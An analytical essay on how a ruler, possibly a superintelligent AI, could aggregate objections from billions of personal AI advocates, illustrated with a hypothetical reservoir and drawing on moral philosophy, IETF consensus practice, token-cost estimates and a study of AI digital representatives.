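# Turning the objections of billions of personal AI advocates into decisions

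## What personal AI advocates are and what they would be asked to do

A personal AI advocate is an AI system that represents one person in a collective decision. It uses information about the person's circumstances and opinions to review plans that could affect them, and states what is wrong with a plan from that person's point of view. No population has such systems today, but the idea is older than ChatGPT, and researchers have tried out several parts of it. One of these is the digital representative, a model trained or prompted to act as a particular person would in a decision procedure.

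The ruler is whoever makes the decision, which could be a government, an agency, or a superintelligent system (an AI far more capable than any human at almost every kind of intellectual work). An objection is a stated reason to change or drop a proposed decision. The aggregator is the process or system that turns the advocates' many objections into something the ruler can act on. It may be part of the ruler or independent of it, which matters because a ruler that runs its own aggregator controls how complaints against it are sorted.

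A superintelligent ruler would have reason to hear people's objections even though it might already know most of what they want. In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman imagines an extreme version of such a ruler, an "algocrat" that has read everything in digital form, holds data on citizens' preferences, and decides by its own judgment of justice which of those preferences deserve attention. (Other writers would give a superintelligence a much more limited governing role.) But Lechterman also criticises government by behavioural data, since what people buy and click on may reflect their vices better than their values. Objections let people correct the impression that such data gives of them.

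### The reservoir

In a hypothetical case, a ruler plans a reservoir that will supply 30 million people with water and flood a valley where 40,000 people live. Before construction starts, the ruler publishes the plan and asks all the personal AI advocates what is wrong with it. Every person on Earth has one, so 8 billion advocates may object.

The plan will bring water to 30 million people and displace 40,000, which is 750 people supplied for each one displaced. Of the people with an advocate, one in 200,000 will be displaced and less than 0.4 per cent will get water. More than 99 per cent of advocates therefore represent people who will neither drink from the reservoir nor lose a home to it, and these advocates can object too.

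Some of the objections are easy to imagine. A farmer in the valley objects that the compensation covers her land but not the years before a new orchard bears fruit. A man in one of the cities short of water objects that repairing its leaking mains would save more water than the reservoir would add. An engineer on another continent, who once worked on a similar slope, objects that the hillside above the dam may slide into the lake. Several hundred million people who have never heard of the valley object to large dams in general.

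A vote would miss nearly all of this. Among the people the plan directly affects, the cities would probably win 30 million to 40,000. The result of a worldwide vote would depend on what people far away happen to think about dams. Either way, the engineer would get at most one vote, even though the plan could kill people if she is right.

### Why anyone would want an advocate

People don't have time to follow every decision themselves. In a 2018 TED talk, César Hidalgo, a physicist who directed the Collective Learning group at the MIT Media Lab, illustrated this with figures from the 114th US Congress. Over two years, the House of Representatives considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000. A citizen who wanted a say on all of them would face more than 80 bills a week, most of them on unfamiliar subjects.

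Opening more channels has not helped much. *Augmented Democracy*, Hidalgo's answers to questions about the talk, cites Decide Madrid, a platform on which residents could direct 30 million euros of public investment in one round, and where only a few proposals ever drew more than a few dozen votes. Chile's Senador Virtual has put senate bills before the public for over a decade and collects a few thousand votes on each. Hidalgo concludes that attention is scarce. That would explain the low participation on both platforms, but people could also be staying away because they doubt that anyone will act on what they say. An advocate saves its person's time, but it does nothing about that doubt unless the ruler has to respond.

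The farmer and the ruler also differ in ability, which matters most if the ruler is superintelligent. If she argued with the ruler directly, it could answer her with forecasts, cost models and precedents that she has no means of checking. It would probably win whether or not she was right, so nobody could learn anything about the plan from her defeat. An advocate could open the cost model, find the line that values a young orchard at zero, and object to it. The advocate would need to know the facts about one farm, about which the ruler may well know less, but it would not have to outthink the ruler on hydrology.

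It is unclear how much an advocate would help. One much weaker than the ruler will lose some arguments it ought to win, just as the farmer would. If the advocate is as capable as the ruler, the same developer may well have made both, and the farmer would have to wonder whether it is on her side.

### Avatars and proxies

Hidalgo proposed to deal with the shortage of attention by automating politicians, which would create a senate with as many senators as there are citizens. Each citizen would create an avatar and give it data such as reading habits, social media activity or the results of psychological tests. The citizen would also choose an algorithm from an open marketplace to predict from that data how he or she would vote on a bill. The avatar could vote automatically, ask the citizen before every vote, or do something in between.

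The talk sounds more radical than Hidalgo's later written proposal, in which he denies wanting to replace existing democracies and asks for unofficial, non-binding experiments. He also admits that the technology of the time could not produce competent digital twins. It has since improved. In *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) drew policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Their models predicted individual choices among these policies better than a rule that assumes people always choose their own side's policies.

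*AI and Lossy Bottlenecks*, a 2023 essay by Bruce Schneier and the AI researcher Tantum Collins, borrows from information theory the idea of a lossy channel, one that loses information. A ballot is very lossy because a voter with detailed views on many issues can only choose between two candidates or parties, or at best four or five. Schneier and Collins imagine that people would instead describe their political preferences at length to an AI system, which would argue for specific policies on their behalf.

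Schneier and Nathan Sanders developed this idea into political proxies in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025). A proxy learns from its owner's voting history and past conversations, and asks the owner questions only when these don't make the owner's position clear. In the most speculative version, millions of proxies debate and vote on laws in one legislature. Schneier and Sanders would also consider proxies for children, animals and future generations. These would be appealing in the reservoir example because the lake may outlast everyone the 8 billion advocates speak for, and the fish in the river have no advocate.

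These schemes end in votes, whereas a personal AI advocate gives a reason and leaves the decision to the ruler. This smaller role is safer in one respect, because an advocate's errors are easier to catch. Somebody can go and check a false claim that the farmer has an orchard, while a vote cast wrongly by a proxy that misjudged its owner is hidden in the total. However, a ruler can ignore a reason much more easily than a lost vote.

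Lechterman makes two criticisms of Hidalgo's plan. The first is that politicians do more than process preferences, since they also negotiate, find experts and exercise judgment. This criticism is much weaker when advocates only raise objections and someone else decides. The second is that the plan neglects deliberation, the public exchange of reasons in which people find out which of their opinions survive scrutiny. This seems to apply just as much to advocates that only object. A farmer whose advocate handles everything never has to hear from the man whose taps run dry. Schneier and Sanders share this worry in their AI Frontiers essay, and add that people might come to believe the AI's version of their preferences and lose any conviction of their own. Hidalgo replies that the predicted votes of a "congress of avatars" could start public debates that would otherwise never happen. Perhaps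 they could, but only if people took part, and low turnout was his reason for wanting avatars.

### Participation, equality, deliberation

The political scientist James Fishkin described the underlying difficulty as a trilemma. Democracies want participation (as many people as possible take part), equality (every voice counts the same) and deliberation (citizens think the question through), but gains in two tend to come at the expense of the third. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans et al., 2026) gives an example for each pair. Large-scale voting achieves participation and equality but doesn't require anyone to think the question through. Online forums let many people argue, but unequal access or organized interests tilt the discussion. Deliberative polls, which are structured discussions on equal terms, are hard to extend to very large groups.

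Advocates seem able to secure participation, and possibly equality, by moving much of the deliberation from people to machines. Everyone would have an advocate, and software isn't short of time as people are. The advocates could all be equally capable, but not if rich people can buy better ones. Fishkin had in mind deliberation by citizens, so it is debatable whether what the advocates do would still count as deliberation.

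The closest thing in existing law is the US procedure of notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and must consider the reasons given in the public's written comments before making the rule final. The agency may adopt the rule even if most commenters oppose it.

### The price of reading

Eight billion objections of 150 words each come to 1.2 trillion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 40,000 years to read them all, so reading them within a year would take a staff of 40,000.

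Language models are much cheaper. Their developers charge by the token, which DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines as the smallest unit of text that a model recognizes, such as a word, a number or a punctuation mark. The objections come to about 1.6 trillion tokens by the usual rule of thumb for English, four tokens to three words, though many other languages need more tokens for the same content. OpenAI lists its low-end model, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 per million input tokens, as *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reported on 22 September. At that rate, reading all the objections costs $160,000, or 0.002 cents each.

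Under other assumptions, the cost is still small for a project that supplies 30 million people. Google has listed Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at $0.30 per million tokens, which would bring the cost to $480,000, or half that for work in batches. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, the list price is $10 per million and the total is $16 million. Having Luna also write a 30-word summary of every objection would add roughly $160,000, because writing costs more per token than reading. A company might not be able to take on such a large order at its list price. But even if the lowest estimate were a hundred times too small, the reading would cost no more than $16 million.

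Reading here means only that a model has processed each text once. Judging the texts can take far more computation, even when the question is only whether two objections make the same point. Eight billion objections form about 32 billion billion pairs, and having Luna compare every pair would cost around $1.3 quadrillion, more than ten times what the world economy produces in a year. A sensible aggregator would use a shortcut instead, but a shortcut can merge two objections that differ in the one respect that matters.

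Checking whether an objection is true can take far more time and money than reading it. A model can read the engineer's warning about the hillside for a five-hundredth of a cent, but checking it may require boreholes and a season of measurements. If one in a million of 8 billion objections deserved a week of an expert's time, checking them would take 8,000 weeks, or about 160 years of work. Someone would first have to identify which 8,000 to check.

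Other objections can't be settled by measurement. Tessler and colleagues recount how the United States changed its rules for allocating donor kidneys. In the early 2000s the system went by time on the waiting list and the extra years of life a recipient could expect. People objected that it might discriminate against the elderly, overlook medical urgency and treat some demographic groups unfairly. Many rounds of public consultation led to a new algorithm that weighs ten variables, which doctors and patient groups widely praised. The process took 20 years. Reading the comments can hardly account for more than a small part of that time, since the participants also had to decide how much urgency should count against age, which reading alone couldn't settle. The reservoir's ruler faces the same sort of question. It can read every objection, but the hard part is judging how much a home in the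 valley should count against a tap in the city.

### From an objection to an answer

Turning the farmer's objection into a decision takes five steps. First, her advocate has to say what she would say, even where that differs from what valley farmers usually say. Second, the aggregator has to group her objection with others like it, without losing it among complaints about dams in general. Third, it has to combine the grouped objections into statements short enough for the ruler to use and close enough to the originals for the people they came from to accept. Fourth, someone has to weigh those statements against each other and against the water supply of 30 million people. Fifth, the ruler has to answer, either by changing the plan or by telling the farmer why it will not.

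Mistakes made early are hard to repair later. If the advocate reports that she wants more money when she actually wants to stay, the aggregator will group her with the people who want more money. Even if the objections are then weighed scrupulously, the ruler may reply with a generous offer that she has no use for.

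## What an objection is and what should make it count

Whether the farmer wants more money or wants to stay affects how the ruler should treat her objection, because an objection can convey at least three things: information, a claim, or a refusal of consent.

Suppose the advocates of three engineers report that a fault line runs under the site of the dam. The ruler should want this information for its own purposes, because the dam can't supply water if it collapses. One sound report is enough, and the danger is no greater if ten million other advocates repeat it. The number of reports matters only as evidence that the fault exists. Three engineers are more convincing than one if each surveyed the site, but not if they all read the same old map.

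A resident of the valley objects that she will lose her home. The ruler planned the flooding and already knows this, so it has little to check. Her objection makes a claim, meaning that the decision's effect on her gives the ruler a reason to decide in her favour. A neighbour who will also lose a home has a further claim, whereas a second report of the fault would not mean there was a second fault. The people who lack water also have claims, and the ruler cannot satisfy everyone, so it has to weigh the claims against each other.

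A people refuse to give up their ancestors' burial ground in the valley. They deny that the ruler may take it without their agreement. They may have no new information for the ruler, and they aren't asking it to weigh their loss against the cities' need for water. If the ruler treated their refusal as a very strong claim, enough people's need for water could still outweigh it. A refusal needs either a veto, which stops the decision, or a threshold, which is the amount of harm the decision must prevent before the ruler may override the refusal.

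Many objections are mixed. The farmer's advocate may report that the cost model values young orchards at zero, claim compensation for the lost years, and add that the farmer does not want to leave. An aggregator that puts one label on each objection will lose part of this one. The several hundred million people who dislike large dams in general are a harder case. *On Limited Aggregation*, a philosophy paper about competing claims, states that someone with nothing at stake has no claim. Unless these people know something about the valley or stand to lose something there, their objections are close to votes.

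### Addressing objections without counting them

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, tries to settle disputes without votes. It has no formal members, so there is no clear way to decide who could vote. In a 1992 talk to its participants, Dave Clark rejected "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code".

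In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282), Resnick (2014) says rough consensus should mean that a working group has addressed every objection, even if it hasn't accommodated them all. To address an objection, the group must understand the alleged flaw and then either change the design or explain why the flaw isn't worth fixing. Resnick advises chairs to ask "Can anyone not live with choice A?" because the more natural question, whether everyone is OK with A, also draws complaints from people who would merely have preferred B.

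Two of his examples show how little the numbers matter. In one, a hundred participants support a protocol, a few warn that it will congest the network, and nobody answers the warning. There is no consensus, however many people say the document is ready, and the group would still have to deal with the warning even if those who gave it lost interest and left. In the other example, a group has considered one member's elegant algorithm and decided to keep the well-tested one. The member recruits a hundred people, some from his company's sales and marketing department, to demand the new algorithm. The chair asks each of them for any information the group has missed, and none replies. The chair may then declare rough consensus for the well-tested algorithm despite their objections.

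Resnick has two main reasons for working this way. A unanimity rule would let one person stop everything by repeating "No!", while a majority vote would let the larger side ignore a valid point and reward whoever recruits the most supporters. He also warns against trades in which two people each drop a sound objection to the other's proposal, because both proposals then go through with their flaws intact. Software advocates could make millions of these trades in an afternoon, so an aggregator would need to record which objections they withdrew and why.

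Rough consensus is the right procedure for the fault line objection, because the dam can't go ahead until someone has answered the three engineers. They would lose any vote. Even proportional representation of statements, which guarantees that the published list includes a statement each sufficiently large group accepts, would not help three people among 8 billion.

The weak point is that somebody has to judge whether the answer is good enough. In the IETF this is the chair, who uses technical judgment, owes the objector a reasoned explanation, and can be overruled on appeal. Resnick concedes that an appeal in the case of the hundred recruits would be incredibly difficult to sort out. Hardie (2013) also contested Resnick's account from within the IETF. He recommended against publishing a draft of it, though he wanted the discussion to continue. He also defended some uses of the "hum", in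 which participants hum instead of raising their hands, that Resnick distrusted.

The ruler that planned the reservoir is a more worrying judge of objections than the chair of a working group, because it would be ruling on complaints about its own plan. If it is superintelligent, people hearing an appeal might also be unable to follow any reasons it gave.

Claims raise another difficulty. Engineers who argue about a protocol mostly want the same thing, a network that works, and they can check a design against agreed requirements. The valley dispute has no agreed requirements. Resnick allows a group to leave a real flaw in place when the vast majority finds the trade-off worthwhile, but the members of an IETF group will often live with the result themselves. In the reservoir case, the vast majority would be city dwellers deciding that the reservoir is worth the loss of someone else's home.

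### Adding up the losses

Utilitarians would weigh the claims by adding them up. The argument is short:

1. Each person's gain or loss from the plan has a size.
2. A loss of a given size matters equally, whoever suffers it.
3. A million losses of that size matter a million times as much as one.
4. The ruler should therefore choose the option with the greatest total gain after subtracting the losses.

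Suppose the cities already have safe water and the reservoir would make it slightly cheaper, saving each of the 30 million people $10 a year for 50 years. The savings come to $15 billion, or $375,000 for every person who loses a home. Unless moving costs each resident more than that, the dam's total benefits exceed its costs. Money is a crude measure, since $10 means more to a poor family than to a rich one, but the ruler would be multiplying a trivial gain by 30 million whatever the measure.

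Suppose instead that the cities have no safe water, and that one in 2,000 of their inhabitants dies every year from drinking the water they have. The reservoir would prevent 15,000 deaths a year. The total overwhelmingly favours building it, and few people would object to that conclusion. Flooding 40,000 people's homes to take $10 off a bill is much harder to accept.

*Double Threshold Prioritarianism*, a paper about priorities in health care, gives a purer example of the difficulty. A health service can cure either one person of a life-threatening pancreatic cancer or 40 million people of a half-hour headache. If the headaches add up to more harm than the cancer, simple addition implies that the service should cure the headaches, which many people would find wrong. Giving extra weight to the worst off raises the number of headaches needed, but with any finite weight, some number would still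 outweigh the cancer.

A utilitarian can reply that nobody can imagine 40 million headaches, so our reaction to them is poor evidence. A stronger reply is that refusing to add up harms also causes problems. The same paper describes a choice between mending one person's broken leg and mending the broken arms of two others, where choosing the arms does not seem obviously wrong. This shows that adding is sometimes acceptable, but it gives no reason to think that enough headaches can outweigh a life.

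### One person's complaint against another's

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon starts from the idea that we should be able to justify our actions to each person they affect. In his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, he calls an act wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A reason for rejecting a principle must be about what it would mean for a single person. "It would be worse for us in total" doesn't count, since no single person suffers the total. The ruler should therefore compare the strongest individual complaint against building with the strongest individual complaint against not building, regardless of how many people share each one.

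Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes Scanlon's best-known example. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. Freeing him would take the station off the air for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that many people are watching. The match has an hour left, and his injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon concludes that Jones should be rescued now, however many people are watching, because no single viewer's loss of fifteen minutes of football compares with an hour of Jones's pain.

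By the same reasoning, slightly cheaper water doesn't justify flooding the valley, because no customer's complaint about a bill is nearly as strong as that of a resident who loses her home. This would be true even if the dam served 3 billion customers and flooded one house.

Whether the city gets safe water depends on whether the ruler judges complaints before or after people die. Beforehand, each city dweller faces a one in 2,000 risk of death a year. A valley resident who is certain to lose her home may have a stronger complaint than that, in which case the ruler spares the valley and 15,000 people die every year. Afterwards, some people will have died from the water, and their complaint is far stronger than that of someone who lost her home. Contractualists, who reason along Scanlon's lines, disagree about which complaint to use. A ruler that plans water supplies, roads and hospitals would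 face this question constantly, because such plans mostly shift small risks among large numbers of people.

Bertram doubts that common moral convictions support Scanlon's verdict on Jones. A commenter under his post makes the more useful criticism that rescuing Jones spares him a harm, while the viewers only miss a benefit. Someone who gives more weight to harms than benefits could rescue Jones and still add them up across people. The two versions of the reservoir also differ in this way, since cheaper water is a benefit and safe water prevents a harm. Our different reactions to them therefore don't prove that Scanlon is right.

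The more serious objection is that numbers surely matter sometimes. If we can save either one person's life or a thousand, comparing only single complaints produces a tie. According to *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism*, contractualists usually argue that their reasoning still favours the larger group when the individual claims are similar. Scanlon argues that an additional person on one side could complain if her presence made no difference to the decision. His argument only breaks ties, which are rare. If one city dweller would suffer something slightly worse than losing a home, comparing single complaints would still require the ruler to flood 40,000 people's homes to spare her.

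### Worse for whom?

John Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, would not even let numbers break a tie. He imagines owning a supply of a life-saving drug. David needs all of it to survive, and five other people need a fifth each. Most people think he should save the five, but if all six were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin to give each of them an even chance.

One of Taurek's arguments is about friendship. He thinks that if David were his friend, he could permissibly give David the drug, even though five others would die. But if five deaths were simply worse than one, and this created a duty to save the five, merely liking David could not cancel that duty. Taurek therefore concludes that there is no such duty.

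His other, deeper argument is that different people's losses do not add up. If David were told that it would be worse if the five died, he could ask, "Worse for whom?" It would be worse for each of the five, but for David it would be worse if he died. Nobody stands to lose more than one life. Taurek treats pain the same way, since many people's minor headaches do not add up to anybody's migraine. He would save five valuable objects from a fire rather than one because he cares about their combined value to him, but with people he cares about what each of them stands to lose.

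When the benefit is cheaper water, this means that no customer could decently ask a resident to give up her home to lower his bill, and 30 million customers have no better reason to ask than each has alone. Taurek claims only that the size of the crowd is no reason to side against her, not that one must side with whoever has the most to lose. When the benefit is safe water, the ruler would compare one death with one lost home. Taurek thinks a private person may save someone's arm rather than a stranger's life, so he would probably let a private owner of the dam site decide either way.

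Taurek said he would toss a coin to decide between saving one person and saving fifty, because he could not see how adding people changed anything. John T. Sanders tests this view on a choice between one person and ten billion. Tossing a coin there too would be consistent, but most people will take it as proof that something has gone wrong.

Other criticisms are more precise. Pomona College's *Do Numbers Count?* (2021), a set of class notes, points out that a parent may pull his son from a burning car before a stranger, but would have to help the stranger if the son were not there. A duty can therefore give way to affection and still be a duty. In the case of the arm, Taurek assumes that what we ought to do must be the same as what the arm's owner ought to do. Parfit, in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), asks whether there is a difference between us and the owner. An obvious candidate is that only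 the owner would lose an arm in the rescue. These criticisms weaken the argument from friendship and the case of the arm, but not the challenge "worse for whom?"

It is also doubtful how far any of this applies to a ruler. Notes from the University of Pittsburgh stress that Taurek's conclusion is about benevolence, and a ruler that spends public resources has duties of justice. Taurek treats public resources separately. In his example, a volcano erupts on an island with many people at the north end and a handful in the south, and the captain of the only Coast Guard ship must choose where to go first. The captain should probably go north, but Taurek would justify this by a policy that the islanders could have agreed on in advance. They could have agreed to save the larger number because, when nobody knew where they would be, that policy gave each of them the best chance of rescue.

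This justification fails if the people in the minority know beforehand that they will be in it. Islanders who live permanently in the south gain less from the policy than those in the north, and Taurek thinks they could insist on lower payments or compensating benefits elsewhere. The people of the valley are in the same position as the southerners, because dams are built in thinly populated valleys and not in city centres. A general policy of building wherever more people gain than lose therefore gives them a poor chance of benefiting.

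Someone might answer that the valley's residents have gained from other public projects at other people's expense. Taurek considers this answer for his southerners and despairs of finding a clear argument in it. A ruler with good records could at least check whether the valley has gained more than it has lost so far. If it has not, the residents have a case for much more than the market price of their houses. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* supports them with a view it attributes to the philosopher John Broome, that giving a good to someone with a stronger claim does not fulfill a duty owed to someone else.

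### Adding up only the strong claims

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, tries to keep what is attractive in both approaches. He would let a large number of serious losses outweigh one death, but no number of trivial ones. His principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, has five parts:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them together.
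3. A claim is stronger the more its holder would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. One should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength.

*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) proposes a test for whether a weaker claim is strong enough to count against a stronger one. It counts if someone who had the weaker claim, and who cared about themselves as much as morality permits, could put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim. A man about to become paraplegic may use his own resources to prevent it, even if they could have saved a stranger's life, so claims to avoid paraplegia count against claims to avoid death. He may not do the same to prevent a headache, so headaches are excluded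 before claims are added up.

In an online survey of 532 people, 64 per cent gave answers that fit this principle. They said that some number of paraplegias could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could. Another 31 per cent said that neither could, and only 4 per cent gave the utilitarian answer that both could. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve does not present them as typical even of philosophers.

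It would presumably be wrong to keep $10 a year rather than spare a stranger the loss of her home, so the claims to cheaper water are excluded and the valley's claims prevail. If the benefit is safe water instead, the strongest claims belong to people who would otherwise die. Most of us think that a person may keep her home even if selling it could save a stranger's life, so the 40,000 claims from the valley are relevant and are added together. Deaths of 15,000 people a year outweigh them, but they might outweigh a single death, which they could not do if the ruler compared only single complaints. Most people would probably want these verdicts, which may be why Scanlon too, according to Voorhoeve, defended a view of this type in part of his book. Scanlon (2025) later wrote in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* that developing a specific moral theory from the idea of justifiability may well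 have been a mistake.

The main objection is that an option nobody will choose can change the decision. Suppose a billion lost fingers outweigh a thousand paraplegias, a thousand paraplegias outweigh one death, and fingers are not relevant to a death. A rescuer who can prevent either the lost fingers or the paraplegias should prevent the lost fingers. If he learns that he has a third option, saving one person from dying, the fingers no longer count and he should prevent the paraplegias.

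Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality works like this too. You may decline to take an asylum seeker into your spare room because you value your privacy. Then a friend asks for the room, which you once promised him. You may not break the promise for the sake of privacy, but you may break it to house the asylum seeker, so you take her in. The promise changes your decision even though you break it. The comparison is fair, but in practice an aggregator still could not discard weak claims at the start, because whether they count depends on which alternatives are still open, and the advocates may keep suggesting new ones.

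In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart describes a related difficulty raised by Joe Horton. On some versions of the view, a losing group can win after both sides gain claims, even if the claims it gains are weaker and fewer than those its rival gains. On others, two groups that would each lose separately can win when someone combines the two choices into one. Hart thinks the view survives, though he grants that Horton's argument narrows the range of acceptable versions. A ruler would be tempted to exploit the second possibility. If bundling the reservoir with a road can turn a defeat into a victory, someone other than the ruler should decide what to bundle.

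Daniel Hausman objects that public health systems treat minor ailments all the time and hardly anyone protests. Voorhoeve answers that a cold can turn into a dangerous infection, and that people may pay more into a system that also treats their small complaints. People did protest when treatments for minor ailments competed with lifesaving ones for money. In 1990, Oregon officials ranked treatments for Medicaid, the health programme for the poor, by cost-effectiveness. Capping teeth ranked above treating terminal appendicitis, and the public was outraged.

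Limited aggregation is the most plausible of these principles for the reservoir, but it needs honest reports of how much each person stands to lose, and advocates would have reasons to exaggerate. Voorhoeve also confines his argument to naturally occurring harms and to choices with certain results. Here the ruler would cause the harm by flooding the valley, and it has only forecasts of the results.

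### When people say no

Rights are meant to protect people from what others would do to them, even when those others have good reasons. They also explain why a person's refusal can count for more than the loss she would suffer if it were overridden. For example, an owner may refuse to sell her land to a buyer who would get far more use out of it.

*Lesser-Evil Justifications* (Gordon-Solmon and Pummer, 2022) sets out a common view that someone may act against a right only if the harm prevented is great enough compared with the stringency of the right. In the standard example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. A threshold for the burial ground could work this way. Lower bills prevent no serious harm, so the ruler would get no closer to the threshold however many customers benefited, but preventing 15,000 deaths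 a year might well cross it.

Philosophers disagree about whether the ruler would then have to build. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer defend the orthodox position that once the threshold is crossed, a person is usually permitted, but not required, to act against the right. Helen Frowe holds that the person must almost always do so. If she is right, a ruler that respected the refusal out of courtesy would wrong the people who die from the water.

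A veto is simpler, but the ruler could not give one to everybody. Among 8 billion advocates, at least one would block almost any plan, like Resnick's participant who keeps saying "No!" The veto would have to be limited to people whose bodies, land or graves the plan would take, and the ruler should not draw up that list alone. Even then, personal advocates are poorly suited to expressing a group's refusal. If 60 per cent of the people whose ancestors lie in the valley refuse and 40 per cent would accept a new cemetery, adding up their advocates' messages does not establish what the group has decided, because it may have elders, a council or a custom for making that decision.

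Derek Parfit suggested asking what people could rationally consent to, which would avoid giving stubborn people a veto. In his example, recounted in *Sufficient Reasons to Act Wrongly*, a rescuer can save either White's life or Grey's leg. Grey could rationally consent to either, since saving her leg is best for her and saving White is best impartially. White could rationally consent only to the rescue of her own life, so the rescuer should save White. By this test, the people might have sufficient reason to give up the burial ground if thousands would otherwise die. But if they could rationally have agreed and did not, they have still refused. The test helps us judge whether their refusal is reasonable, and the ruler would need a further argument to treat them as having consented.

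### Why ask, if the ruler can predict the answer?

A superintelligent ruler might be able to predict what every advocate would write. If it can, and the purpose of objections is to inform the ruler, then asking for them seems to waste everyone's time.

This argument is strongest when applied to information. A ruler that has surveyed the site thoroughly will know about the fault before the engineers mention it. But intelligence does not replace evidence. If one of the engineers saw cracked rock in a tunnel thirty years ago and never wrote it down, the ruler may guess that someone remembers something like this but not know which hill it concerns. A ruler with a wrong model of the hillside could also easily build the same error into its simulation of the engineer who is supposed to correct it. Reading the objections takes so little effort that the ruler would have to be extraordinarily sure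 of its predictions to do without them.

Prediction is less helpful with claims. The ruler might estimate what a home means to its owner better than she could put it into words, and weigh her claim accordingly. But if its estimate is wrong, it may be wrong in the same direction about all 40,000 residents, and nobody outside has had a chance to notice. Some residents also won't know what they would accept until someone asks them and they have to think about it. And if Scanlon is right that the ruler must be able to justify the plan to each person, each person should be able to answer back. A ruler that argues both sides in private may reach the correct decision without having justified it to the residents.

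Predicting people's answers hardly reduces the need for their consent. If your neighbour correctly predicts that you would lend him your car and takes it without asking, he still doesn't have your permission. Doctors treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would agree, but that is because doctors cannot ask them, and the ruler can ask its people. A predicted refusal is more useful than a predicted yes. If the ruler is confident that the people will not give up their burial ground, it has a good reason to look for another site before asking them.

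An advocate that answers without consulting its person is predicting that person's view too. This hardly matters if it passes on a true report about the fault, because anyone can check the rock. But its failure to object to the loss of the burial ground is not the person's consent unless the person authorised it to consent or confirms the answer.

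## Whether an AI advocate says what its person would say

A sensible test of an advocate's faithfulness can't simply compare its words with its person's. If the farmer's advocate objects to the zero for young orchards in the ruler's cost model, it is saying something she wouldn't have said, because she has never seen the model, but she will probably be grateful. The test should pass that advocate and fail one that imitates her spelling and temper perfectly but gets wrong whether she wants to stay.

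### The same outcome in different words

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar et al., 2025) judges a digital representative by its effect on the group's decision. The paper treats a collective decision as a procedure that takes in what the participants say and produces an outcome. Each participant's payoff is how much they like that outcome. A model that speaks for one participant represents her well if the participants can expect the same payoffs when it takes her place.

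Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind think it is too strict to require a perfect copy, a model exactly as likely as the person to say any given thing, because two messages can differ in style and have the same effect. Comparing words can also miss errors that matter. Many procedures run over several rounds, and a small departure from what the person would have said in the first round may grow by the last. They prove that a perfect copy always passes their test, but that a model can also pass without being one.

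But the result depends heavily on the procedure. If the aggregator discards every objection from the valley, the outcome is the same whether the farmer's advocate defends her orchard, praises the dam or submits something irrelevant, so all three would count as perfect representation. The formal definition accounts for this by taking the largest gap in payoffs across a class of procedures. An irrelevant submission then fails as long as one procedure in the class would have taken the farmer's objection into account. Testing advocates only with the ruler's own aggregator would remove this protection.

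The definition also fits an advocate imperfectly, because it requires the outcome that the person would have reached herself. If the farmer's advocate wins compensation that she could not have won alone, her payoff changes, and the change counts against the advocate. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025), which proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate that votes, compares hiring the delegate to hiring a lawyer, who pursues the client's interests with expertise the client lacks. For advocates, a better standard might be the outcome the farmer would have reached if she had known everything her advocate knows. But nobody can observe that outcome, and an advocate could use the standard to excuse contradicting her. A human lawyer's client can guard against this by reading the lawyer's letter before it is sent.

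### Replacing people's critiques

Jarrett and colleagues tested their definition on records of discussions that the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, had run in the United Kingdom. In each discussion, three to five people considered a contested question, such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. Everyone wrote an opinion, the mediator drafted a group statement, everyone critiqued the draft, and the mediator revised it. The records covered 1,662 discussions and 2,290 participants.

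The researchers fine-tuned two language models (trained them further on examples) to write a participant's critique. The models had 1 billion and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), both small by today's standards. Each model received the question, the draft, the opinion the participant had just written, and the participant's opinions and critiques on other questions. The test used 330 episodes whose participants and questions did not appear in the training data.

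One participant accepted the wealth tax in principle but feared that a severe one would drive the wealthy abroad. The fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model produced a critique that supported the draft and included the caveat that the tax should not be so severe that people leave the country. The smaller fine-tuned model produced a polite, plausible critique that supported the draft and included praise for how it captured the nuances of the issue, but left out the participant's only objection.

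To measure outcomes, the researchers replaced either one participant's critique or everyone's with critiques written by models, and had the mediator revise the draft again. The participants' estimated agreement with the revised statement fell little or not at all when the models were fine-tuned, but considerably when the same models were not. This is a success for the definition, because the fine-tuned models led to statements of about the same value to the participants without reproducing their sentences.

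But the mediator may account for part of the success. A large language model also compared the new statements with the originals. When the researchers replaced everyone's critique, the gap between the weakest representatives and the best possible score was 30 per cent. When they replaced only one critique, the gap was 13 per cent. Jarrett and colleagues think it shrank because the mediator disregards outlying critiques, as they had seen it do. A bad representative does little damage if the mediator would have ignored the person anyway. The three engineers who know about the fault line are outliers too, so an aggregator of this kind might lose their warning even if their advocates reported it word for word.

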